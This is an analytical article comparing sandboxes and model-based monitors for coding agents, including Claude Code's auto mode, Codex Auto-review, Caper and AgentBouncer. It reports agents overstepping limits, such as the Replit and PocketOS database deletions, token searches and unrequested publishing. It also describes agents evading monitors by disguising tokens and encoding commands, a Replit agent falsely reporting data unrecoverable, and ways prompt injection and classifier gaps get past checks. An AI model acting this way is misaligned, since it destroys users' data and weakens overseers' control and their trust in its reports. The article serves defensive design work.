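The default exceptions include installing packages that the project already declares and pushing to the current repository. In March, the exception for pushes covered only the session's working branch, and auto mode blocked direct pushes to the main branch. Anthropic has since extended it to ordinary pushes to the main branch, so a team that wants a person to check them first has to add its own rule or protect the branch on the server.

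Anthropic gives the order in which the classifier applies its rules:

1. A hard denial blocks the action, whatever the user has said.
2. A soft denial blocks destructive actions such as force-pushes, unless one of the next two steps clears them.
3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft denial.
4. Explicit user intent overrides any remaining soft denial, if the user's message directly and specifically describes the action.

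Hard denials are one of the 2026 additions. The built-in one blocks data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The force-push matches a soft denial, and the exception for ordinary pushes doesn't cover it, so the verdict depends on what the developer wrote. A request to clean up the pull request is too general to count as consent, so the classifier should block the push. It should allow the push if the developer wrote "force-push this branch".

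The classifier sometimes gets this wrong. Anthropic examined dangerous actions the classifier had allowed, and in most cases it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In one example, it allowed a force-push after the user asked for a pull request to be cleaned up. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

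An approval normally covers one action and has to name what makes it dangerous, such as the branch. Users can also add restrictions. If a developer says not to deploy before a review, the classifier should block deployments until the developer lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the review has happened. But the classifier rereads these restrictions from the conversation each time, so a restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

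Auto mode can also give the user's words more weight than almost anything else. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much excess privilege agent defenses leave open, tested auto mode by instructing the agent to propose particular calls. Auto mode denied some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's input. This makes sense if the user is the authority on what the agent may do, but it also suggests that auto mode gives little protection when a user pastes in a harmful instruction without reading it.

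Auto mode needs some upkeep too. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories configured for it when the session started. An organization has to add entries for other repositories, storage and internal services, or the classifier may block routine work. The entries are written in ordinary language, and Anthropic advises describing the infrastructure as one would to a new engineer. That is easier than writing a sandbox policy, but a careless entry can still mark the wrong place as safe for company data. A developer's personal allow rule can also override an organization's soft denials, so organizations need hard denials or ordinary deny rules for limits that must hold.

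### After a denial

The agent receives the refusal as the output of its tool call. In most sessions, the refusal includes the rule that the force-push broke. The agent is instructed to find a safer path and not to try to bypass the block. It might leave its untidy commits as they are and push normally, or ask the developer. A mistaken block therefore usually does little harm, because the agent loses one attempt and the session continues.

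Letting an agent continue after a block also gives it more chances if it is hijacked or overeager. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Users can't change these thresholds.

The limit does much less in unattended runs, where there is nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic said Claude Code would terminate such a run. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so an unattended agent can keep trying variations of a forbidden action.

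### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier sees the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the outputs of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a branch was its own, and a classifier that read the claim could accept it without evidence.

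Planted instructions enter a session through tool outputs, and they can't manipulate a classifier that never receives those outputs. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address for validation. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the agent's attempt to send secrets to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block the attempt.

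Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Anthropic thinks the extra text made the record harder to follow and gave the agent more opportunity to sway the verdict. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

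The drawback is that the classifier often can't identify what a command refers to. If the agent cancels a job by its number and the user never gave that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

Yang and colleagues measured the errors caused by leaving out tool outputs. They used a checking procedure modeled on the one in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, which also leaves them out. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the procedure approved 60% of the wrong cancellations, because the command contained only a number and the owner's name appeared in an earlier output. When it could read the outputs, it approved 4%. Yang and colleagues didn't test planted text in those outputs, the threat Anthropic had in mind, so the result doesn't show whether the protection is worth the additional wrong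 approvals.

A monitor can also miss the effects of project files that the agent didn't write. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same standard command in two workspaces. In one, the project's build script deletes only files that the compiler can regenerate, but in the other it deletes the source code and the repository's history. A monitor that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two cases apart.

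A system called Caper runs each command before judging it. It takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command with the network off, and records the files the command changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

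Wu and colleagues tested Caper on tasks with harmful behavior hidden in a project's own tools. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. But Caper can't roll back anything that has left the container, so it still depends on a hard limit and has to keep the network closed while the command runs.

Anthropic has since given the classifier a few more facts while still withholding raw outputs. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether any such work exists. An organization's own scripts can also attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent, so a rule there against force-pushing reaches both the agent and the classifier. However, a project's CLAUDE.md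 often comes from its repository, so an attacker who can change that file can add text that the classifier will read.

In August, Anthropic said that the classifier also checks whether a push or pull request is going to a public, private or trusted repository. When Claude Code sends the classifier request itself, the classifier doesn't receive the output of commands that look up a repository's visibility, so it treats the repository as private unless the host and name, or something the user wrote, indicate otherwise. The rules against pushing secrets apply to private repositories too, but other confidential material could still end up in a public repository that the classifier treated as private.

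### Rules the user never stated

Monitors are supposed to do better than fixed rules because they can read the request, but that advantage shrinks when the request leaves out the limit that matters. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and cleaning up branches. They compared each proposed action with a reference answer that defined what the agent could change. The agents proposed 143 actions outside those limits, and the products' monitors approved between 54% and 93% of them.

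In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or any tool output. A careful person reading the same text couldn't have known the rule either, though they could have asked. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates probably overstate how often monitors miss such actions in ordinary work.

Yang and colleagues then replayed the same actions with one added sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and part of the project. The miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the monitors also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Using a stronger model instead didn't lower the miss rate for Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to do the detailed review and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

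The same sentence also improved the agents' behavior. When they repeated the full tasks with it, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. For well-meaning agents on these tasks, a clear request removed most of the need for a monitor. But Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the reference answers, which made them complete and correct. Real users would have to work out the limits themselves.

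This weakens the claim that a monitor avoids the difficulty of least privilege, because someone still has to decide whose files the agent may delete. But a monitor lets the user state that decision in a sentence, including distinctions that file permissions may not capture. It can also apply general caution where the user has given no instructions.

### Planted instructions and work passed to other agents

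The classifier is safe from text in tool outputs, but the agent still has to read them. Anthropic therefore runs a separate probe on its servers that scans file contents, web pages and other outputs before the agent sees them. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe leaves it in place and adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.

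A successful attack then has to get past the probe, redirect the agent despite any warning, and produce a tool call that the classifier accepts as safe and in line with the user's request. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than beating either check alone, particularly because the classifier never receives the attacker's text. The combination is weakest when the attacker wants something close to the user's task. If the user has asked the agent to update a package, a planted instruction that only changes which version it picks may lead to a tool call that looks ordinary to the classifier.

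Agents can also pass part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. Inside the subagent's session, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message. If the main agent tells the subagent to delete a set of branches, the deletion looks fully authorized to a monitor that checks for user consent, even if the user never asked for it. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said.

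The subagent's own tool calls go through the same process as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. If the review finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, but with a security warning at the top, and the main agent has to decide what to do with it. By then, any harmful action that got past the earlier checks has already happened.

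### Reviewing sessions afterwards

Auto mode has to decide quickly because the agent is waiting, so it reads only part of the record. A monitor that runs afterward can use a slower model and read everything. OpenAI described monitoring its internal coding agents this way in March 2026. The monitor, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the full session, including tool calls, tool outputs and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

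The program covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom and local setups. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

The monitor found agents that had encoded commands to get around monitoring, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. After an automated process asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began answering with fake instructions, including one to delete login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, not a serious attempt at prompt injection.

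OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions in pursuit of the user's goal, but it found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, along with cases they hadn't reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch an agent that was trying to hide.

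A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share the agent's faults or fail to report the agent. OpenAI tried to reduce this risk by checking each session several times with different monitors, including older models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools, and said it had expanded the monitoring.

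Access to the agent's reasoning lets this kind of monitor detect a bad plan behind an action that looks harmless, which auto mode's classifier can't do. It also exposes the monitor to the agent's excuses and to planted text. This risk differs from the one Anthropic was guarding against, because a mistaken verdict doesn't give the agent permission to do anything. But if the text causes the monitor to miss a problem, a human reviewer may never look at the session.

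Reading the full record also helps a monitor catch harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner would not recognize it, and stated this purpose in its reasoning and its messages to the user. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and a monitor that judged only the latest command might have approved all of them.

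OpenAI responded with a monitor that tracks the session as it runs and can pause it. The user then inspects what happened and decides whether the agent may continue. This can stop a bad plan partway through if the monitor detects it before the harmful step. Auto mode's classifier can also use earlier tool calls as context, but it doesn't receive the model's reasoning, which is where this model explained itself.

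A check before each action can prevent harm done by a single command, such as deleting a database, which a review after the session can't. But if the check misses the danger, the command runs. A review can still lead someone to cancel a stolen key before an attacker uses it, or to stop the agent before it does more damage. It can also reveal habits that no single action shows. OpenAI used such findings to build new tests and retrain its model.

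Even a quick response cannot undo some actions. OpenAI had told the same long-running model to post its results from a public contest only to the company's internal chat, but the model published them on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

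## The case for using both, and how agent platforms do it

When a coding agent runs a project's tests in a sandbox with no network access, nobody needs to judge each file that the tests open. If the agent then asks to download a new package, whether to allow it depends on the package and what the user wanted. People who favor layering use hard limits for cases that can be decided in advance, and use judgment only for requests to cross those limits.

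With this division, the monitor makes fewer mistakes. Suppose it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, and an agent takes 10,000 of them. If the monitor judges every action, it wrongly blocks about 100. If a sandbox lets 9,000 run without review, the monitor wrongly blocks about 10. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the actions that still need review tend to be harder to judge.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the monitor in Codex, advises users with too many reviews to fix the sandbox first, for example by making a scratch folder writable or allowing one precise test command. It advises against training the monitor to approve a stream of routine requests.

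The monitor can also make a strict sandbox more tolerable. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that constant approval prompts make a sandbox less safe in practice, because frustrated users switch to Full Access (a Codex mode with no sandbox), write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that starts with "python". One user's settings always allowed the agent to launch another copy of Codex with its protections off.

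OpenAI also uses layers beyond the sandbox and the monitor. Bolin (2026), in *Codex サンドボックスの内部*, the Japanese edition of an engineering post on the Codex sandbox, calls this approach defense in depth, in which training and alignment are the foundation and the harness adds further protections. For agents that run persistently, OpenAI combines the sandbox and the monitor with a separate identity for each agent and detailed logging.

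If a monitoring model can approve actions outside the sandbox, the sandbox is no longer a hard limit, and the security of each approved request depends on the chance that the model judged it correctly. Layering solves this only if there are some limits the monitor cannot lift. In Codex, a user can turn off approval requests, so the monitor has nothing to review and the agent stays inside the sandbox. Withholding a credential has a similar effect.

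Users also have to know how the layers differ. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation. Instructions are only advice to the agent, while the harness or the operating system enforces the other three. Soldani thinks users most often lose control of an agent because they confuse these layers, for example when a team writes its security standards into an instruction file and assumes that the agent must follow them. The distinction is slightly less sharp in auto mode, because its classifier also reads the instruction file.

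### How Codex reviews a request to leave the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Until then, Codex users had to choose between approving every action that crossed the sandbox boundary and using Full Access. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. The sandbox stays the same, including its network setting and protected files.

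For the developer with the failing tests, the process might go like this:

1. The agent reads the code, edits files in the workspace and runs the tests. All of this happens inside the sandbox, and nobody reviews it.
2. The agent finds that an outdated package causes the failure. The sandbox has no network access, so the agent makes an escalation request to download the new version.
3. Codex sends the reviewer the exact request and a compact transcript of the session.
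4. The reviewer weighs the likely harm against what the user authorized, then returns a decision and a reason.
5. If the reviewer approves, Codex runs the download. If not, the agent has to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the developer.

The reviewer also handles file edits outside the workspace, visits to new websites in the agent's browser, and calls to outside tools that require approval. Codex still asks the user before the agent controls a desktop application.

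OpenAI wants the reviewer to block actions that could do serious or lasting harm, such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security settings, and permanently destroying data. The reviewer can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. Organizations can replace part of the policy with their own, and their version takes precedence over a user's.

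Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewing agent because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which pushes it to treat the boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, which also makes its decisions easier to test. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. More powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user meant in OpenAI's tests.

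Codex's reviewer usually gets more information than auto mode's classifier. OpenAI includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs in the transcript, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. The extra information can show who owns the job a number refers to, but it also exposes the reviewer to planted instructions and the agent's excuses. In OpenAI's red-teaming, people and AI systems sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

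After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any result other than a denial resets the first count, so the second threshold is needed to stop an agent that mixes forbidden requests with acceptable ones. Ending the turn is stricter than Claude Code's approach in unattended runs, where the agent keeps working after repeated blocks.

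A review can also time out. Codex reports a timeout to the agent separately, with a note that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Because Codex runs the action only after approval, a timeout presumably leaves it blocked.

The user can approve a denied action, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, and the reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action. An employee can therefore correct a mistaken denial without being able to override the company's rules.

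### What happened to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

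With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Auto-review reduced the interruptions to three, a 240-fold drop, close to OpenAI's general estimate of roughly 200-fold. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the task and on how the user configures the sandbox. A tighter sandbox would send more actions to review.

The snapshot is good evidence that the system interrupts people less, but much weaker evidence of safety, because it doesn't include how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or how many of the 7 denials were necessary. OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. But if users approve almost everything by reflex, the reviewer's agreement with them doesn't show good judgment.

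The reviewer never saw the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, and some could have been damaging. For example, if the credentials file in Qu and colleagues' tidy-up task is in the workspace, the agent can delete it without requesting escalation, so neither layer of Codex would stop the deletion.

The two layers in Codex mostly cover different actions. The sandbox restricts what the agent does inside its boundary, and the reviewer evaluates requests to cross it. If the reviewer wrongly approves a command to run outside the sandbox, the sandbox can't limit the damage. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer missed about one in ten overeager actions.

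Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to give firm guarantees. They say Auto-review is not a defense against a scheming model, which could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They call the system a compromise and hope that agents can eventually have the same permissions as employees, perhaps as soon as late 2026.

### Claude Code puts the monitor first

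In Claude Code, by contrast, the user's permission rules apply first, and then the classifier evaluates most shell commands and network operations. The operating-system sandbox for shell commands is a separate setting. According to Anthropic, permission modes determine whether an action runs, and isolation limits what the action can reach once it does.

Anthropic lets an organization set deny rules that neither the user nor the classifier can override, and these rules apply even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks. But a rule about a shell command matches the command as written, so a rule that requires approval for pushes can miss a push with its options in a different order. For teams that need a more thorough check, Anthropic suggests a script that inspects the whole command.

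With the sandbox on, a command can pass through both layers. The classifier may classify a test command as safe, and the sandbox then keeps it from reading or changing files outside the permitted folders. This limits the damage if the classification is wrong. Auto mode and the sandbox work independently, with a few exceptions, so turning one on doesn't turn on the other.

In Claude Code, the sandbox and the classifier work closely together to control network access. Sandboxed commands start with no network access. According to Anthropic, the agent lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox allows connections to those hosts for that command only, and Claude Code checks each connection against the list without running the classifier again. A user's allow rule for the command doesn't skip this review, because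 the rule covers the command but not its destinations.

Suppose the agent needs to reach a package registry to update the outdated package. The classifier can approve the registry because the update fits the task. If the package's installation script then tries to send data to an unlisted server, the connection fails even though the classifier approved the command. A fixed allowlist would also block that connection, but someone would have to add the registry beforehand, and every later command could reach it.

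The classifier also covers gaps in the sandbox. By default, it blocks attempts to obtain the host machine's credentials, to connect to neighboring containers that the agent didn't start, or to reach the internet through a tunnel. A well-configured container would make most of these impossible. If the configuration leaves one possible, the classifier may still recognize the attempt as suspicious even though the operating system permits it.

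Some setups weaken the monitoring. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes tool calls, and the classifier reviews the program once before it runs instead of reviewing each call. Deny rules still apply to those calls, but Anthropic warns that the agent can run shell commands in forms that the rules don't match. A sandbox would be more useful here than in an ordinary session, because its restrictions don't depend on how a command is written.

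Claude Code also limits who can change the layers. A project's settings files can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks. The classifier ignores auto mode rules in those files, because otherwise anyone who could commit to the repository could write exceptions for themselves.

### What is on by default

Codex starts with a sandbox and no monitor. OpenAI says Codex may limit the agent to reading until the user marks the folder as trusted.

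The user answers escalation requests unless someone has chosen Auto-review. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), an independent guide from May, lists the user as the default reviewer. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), from the same site, reports that Codex added an option in August to hand approvals to Auto-review when launching a session, without editing the settings file.

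Claude Code, by contrast, starts with a monitor and no sandbox. Anthropic made auto mode the default on individual and team plans in August, then extended that default to every plan. In version 2.1.283 or later, auto mode is the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, including sessions that reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. In late October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

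Claude Code does not always start in auto mode. If the user or organization has set a different default, it uses that. It starts in Manual mode, which asks before most actions, if the model is too old to support auto mode or if the organization uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Runs started by a script also begin in Manual mode. Since there may be nobody to ask during these runs, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. A developer who wants a script to run with the classifier has to select auto mode.

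Claude Code's shell sandbox is optional on every plan. Individual users can turn it on, and organizations can require it through managed settings. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so Windows users need a Linux environment, a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic doesn't require isolation for unattended runs in auto mode, but recommends it as an additional defense. If users skip permission checks, Anthropic tells them to always isolate the whole process, because isolation is then their main protection.

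The table compares these setups on a user's own machine.

| Setup | How it starts | What hard limits cover | Who judges what | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with user approvals | Default | File access and network access of shell commands | The user judges escalation requests | Damage inside the workspace |
| Codex with Auto-review | User or organization selects it | The same | A second Codex agent judges most escalation requests | Damage inside the workspace, and harmful requests that the reviewer approves |
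| Claude Code in auto mode | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | Nothing beyond the limits of the user's own account | A classifier judges most shell commands and network operations | Harmful project edits, commands under narrow allow rules, and anything the classifier misses |
| Claude Code in auto mode with the shell sandbox | User or organization turns on the sandbox | File access and network access of shell commands | The classifier judges commands and the hosts they need | Harmful project edits, and tools that run outside the sandbox |

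Outside tools are a weak point in both products because neither shell sandbox contains them. Codex relies partly on a tool's annotations to determine whether to review a call, so a harmful call may run without review if the annotations are wrong. In Claude Code, the classifier can still evaluate calls to these tools.

### A monitor that decides on system calls

Caper judges a command's effects after a trial run. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that judges them while the command runs. A model decides what the command may do, and the operating system's kernel enforces each decision before the action takes effect.

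In AgentBouncer's main example, an attacker offers the agent a tool that checks whether a code change is well formed but also tries to delete a system file of group passwords. The call looks harmless and its result looks normal to a monitor that reads only the session, but AgentBouncer detects the attempted deletion and blocks it while letting the rest of the tool run.

AgentBouncer intercepts the system calls that a command uses to open files, start programs, manage processes and connect to the network. For each one, it looks for an earlier decision from the same task, then checks a fixed list of 60 permissions for common needs such as system programs and shared libraries. It also checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder or group of web addresses. It queries the model only if none of these applies.

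The model considers whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should always refuse unsafe access. The less clearly necessary the access is, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. For example, if a user asks the agent to add a folder to the shell's search path, the model should let it edit the shell's startup file, but it should refuse that edit if the user only asked for an updated README.

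For encrypted web traffic, a proxy shows the model the full address and content of each request. In one attack, a command read a configuration file and tried to send it to an unrelated server. The model usually allowed the read, which was harmless on its own, but denied every attempt to send the file.

When AgentBouncer refuses access, the command gets an ordinary permission error and can often carry on. The agent then receives a note about what AgentBouncer blocked.

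Joos and Pradel tested the system on 340 attacks. They attempted each of 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or changing sensitive files, in four ways: planting an instruction in the task description, giving the agent a malicious tool, planting text that told the agent to run a malicious script already on the machine, and planting code that ran when the agent tested or loaded the project. During the attacks, the agent was working on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests for the solutions. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both the agent and the monitor.

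The table compares AgentBouncer with several alternatives. The last column covers 85 tasks without an attack.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules about tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Drift: a model checks calls against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model classifies each call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel: a model reviews events just after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
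| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed list only | 0% | 8.2% |

LlamaGuard-Tool came close to AgentBouncer on security, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel let the agent solve slightly more tasks than AgentBouncer did, but it kills a process only after the process has acted, and in 24 attacks the full damage had already occurred. AgentBouncer blocked something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% failed as a result.

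The last row is weaker support for layering than it seems. The fixed rules stopped every attack but left the agent almost useless, and they didn't let it write to the project, which any practical coding sandbox would allow. None of the alternatives was an ordinary sandbox like Codex's, with a writable workspace and no network access. Such a sandbox would probably have stopped many of these attacks, so the test doesn't show how much the model would add to one.

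The experiment gives better evidence that the layers can share the work efficiently. Tasks without an attack averaged 28,167 access decisions, of which the model made only 7.8. The fixed list settled 96.7%, and nearly all the rest reused earlier decisions. Joos and Pradel calculate that asking the model every time would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the list and reused decisions, AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent. That is still a 79% increase in time, which would matter more when someone is waiting for each answer than in a long background run.

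Reusing decisions carries some risk. In one run, the model allowed a harmless read and extended the permission to a whole system folder, which later let an attack read a setting there without review. Errors like this accounted for 2 of the 36 successful attacks. Most of the others involved actions that didn't look clearly malicious, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere.

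The model also lacks some information it needs. It sees which file a command would change but not the new content, and 5 of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in a shell startup file succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest showing it the content, but that might not help with code that looks harmless when the agent writes it and does damage later, when an automated build runs it outside AgentBouncer's control.

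## Which failures each approach can catch

People who put hard limits first think the danger comes mainly from what an agent can access, while those who put monitors first think it comes from what the agent is trying to do and whether the user wanted it. Real incidents offer a test, because if the first group is right, narrower access would have prevented most of them without interfering with the work.

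Anthropic's March post on auto mode describes five incidents adapted from the company's internal log. Anthropic chose them to illustrate what auto mode should block, so they aren't a neutral sample. The post also says only that the classifier would block such actions under its rules, and doesn't report what it caught.

### Five incidents from Anthropic's log

The agent that was supposed to clean up old branches listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a delete command. A hard limit could easily have stopped this. The proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions refuses all branch deletions, and setting such a limit only requires deciding that agents never need to delete branches. But the limit also blocks the deletion when a user does want old remote branches removed, because it doesn't distinguish dead branches from live ones.

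A monitor could have stopped the deletion too. The request was vague and the deletion was irreversible, so the monitor could have blocked it without working out what the user meant. It would have needed the list of branches matching the pattern to judge whether the deletion would do any harm, but auto mode's classifier doesn't receive command outputs.

Another agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Anthropic would block this because the tokens might be meant for a different task. A hard limit works better here. If the sandbox contains only the credential that the task needs, the search finds no other tokens, and nobody has to foresee the error or the search. A monitor may detect the search late because auto mode approves most read-only actions without review. A search with the agent's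 file tools could therefore bypass the classifier until the agent used a token it had found. The classifier would then need information about what the token was for.

The loss of PocketOS's production database in April 2026 began in a similar way. According to Notebookcheck, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token and used the one it found to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The incident took nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The token had broad permissions across environments, and Railway's interface let a single call wipe the volume and its backups without confirmation. A token that worked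 only in staging would have limited the damage to that environment. A monitor might have blocked the deletion because nobody had requested it, but it would have had at most nine seconds to act.

The two approaches are more evenly matched on the agent that guessed which job to cancel. A compute cluster already records who owns each job, so it could give the agent an identity that can cancel only its user's jobs. That would protect a colleague's work, but the agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's own jobs. A monitor can block the guess because the user never named that job, but to approve a correct guess, it would need the job's name and owner, which are in an earlier output. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by letting agents delete the exact jobs they created earlier in the same session, while blocking cluster commands that affect more than what the user named.

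In the fourth incident, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it as a gist, a snippet hosted on GitHub. An allowlist without GitHub would have stopped it, but many coding tasks need GitHub. A token without permission to create gists would have been a better limit, but only if someone had thought of gists beforehand. Monitoring requires less foresight. The monitor can block the post because the user never asked to publish anything, without establishing whether the script is confidential.

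The last agent was deploying software when a preliminary check failed, so it ran the command again with a flag that skips verification. Most of the information a monitor needs to catch this is in the command itself, and auto mode by default blocks flags that disable a safeguard. A more reliable solution is for the deployment service to run the check itself and ignore the flag. The sandbox on the developer's machine can't enforce the check, because both versions of the command contact the same server with the same credential.

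An offline sandbox would have stopped all of these actions except the credential search, but agents can't deploy software or manage cluster jobs offline. Most of the limits that would have still allowed this work are set in other systems, such as the git server, the cluster and the deployment service. A developer may not be authorized to change those systems but can turn on a monitor with one setting. This is a practical reason to use monitors even where a hard limit would be more reliable.

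### The Replit database

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing in the production system was supposed to change.

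The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze. The app also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized, and the agent could write to it directly.

Separate development and production databases would have prevented the deletion if the agent had credentials only for the development one. Replit needed to know which database held live data to set that limit, but it didn't need to predict what the agent might do. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation within three days.

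A monitor could probably have stopped the deletion as well. Lemkin had repeatedly ruled out almost any change, so the monitor would not have needed to know that the database was live. But it would have had to keep track of those warnings through a project that had already taken more than 100 hours. Auto mode can lose such a restriction when it condenses a long conversation.

The agent later told Lemkin that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent also told him the data was unrecoverable, and he then recovered it. Anyone reviewing an incident therefore needs logs and backups that don't depend on what the agent says.

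Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the production database and lets it read only a copy. Data can still be lost, because the agent's changes to the structure of the development database reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection then depends on the user's judgment. The restriction applies to the production database that Replit manages, so it presumably doesn't help if an app uses an outside database whose credentials are available to the agent.

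### When the task needs the dangerous access

Narrower access would have prevented the Replit and PocketOS losses without hindering the work much. In other cases, the agent does damage using access it needs.

An agent that submits code has to be able to push it. A git server can protect the main branch from force-pushes, but banning them on every branch would block ordinary work, because developers often rewrite the history of their own branches. The risk depends on whose commits would be lost. Auto mode's rules use the session's history as a rough guide to whose commits they are. For example, Anthropic says auto mode blocks the agent from amending the latest commit if the agent didn't create it in that session.

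The tidy-up task described by Qu and colleagues raises the same problem with files. Three of the four agents in their example deleted the only copy of the production credentials, which was in the folder they were cleaning. The sandbox has to let an agent write to that folder to clean it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a finer limit in Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Cowork can open a folder with permission to read and write but not delete. This would have kept the agents from deleting the credentials file, but also from deleting the trash.

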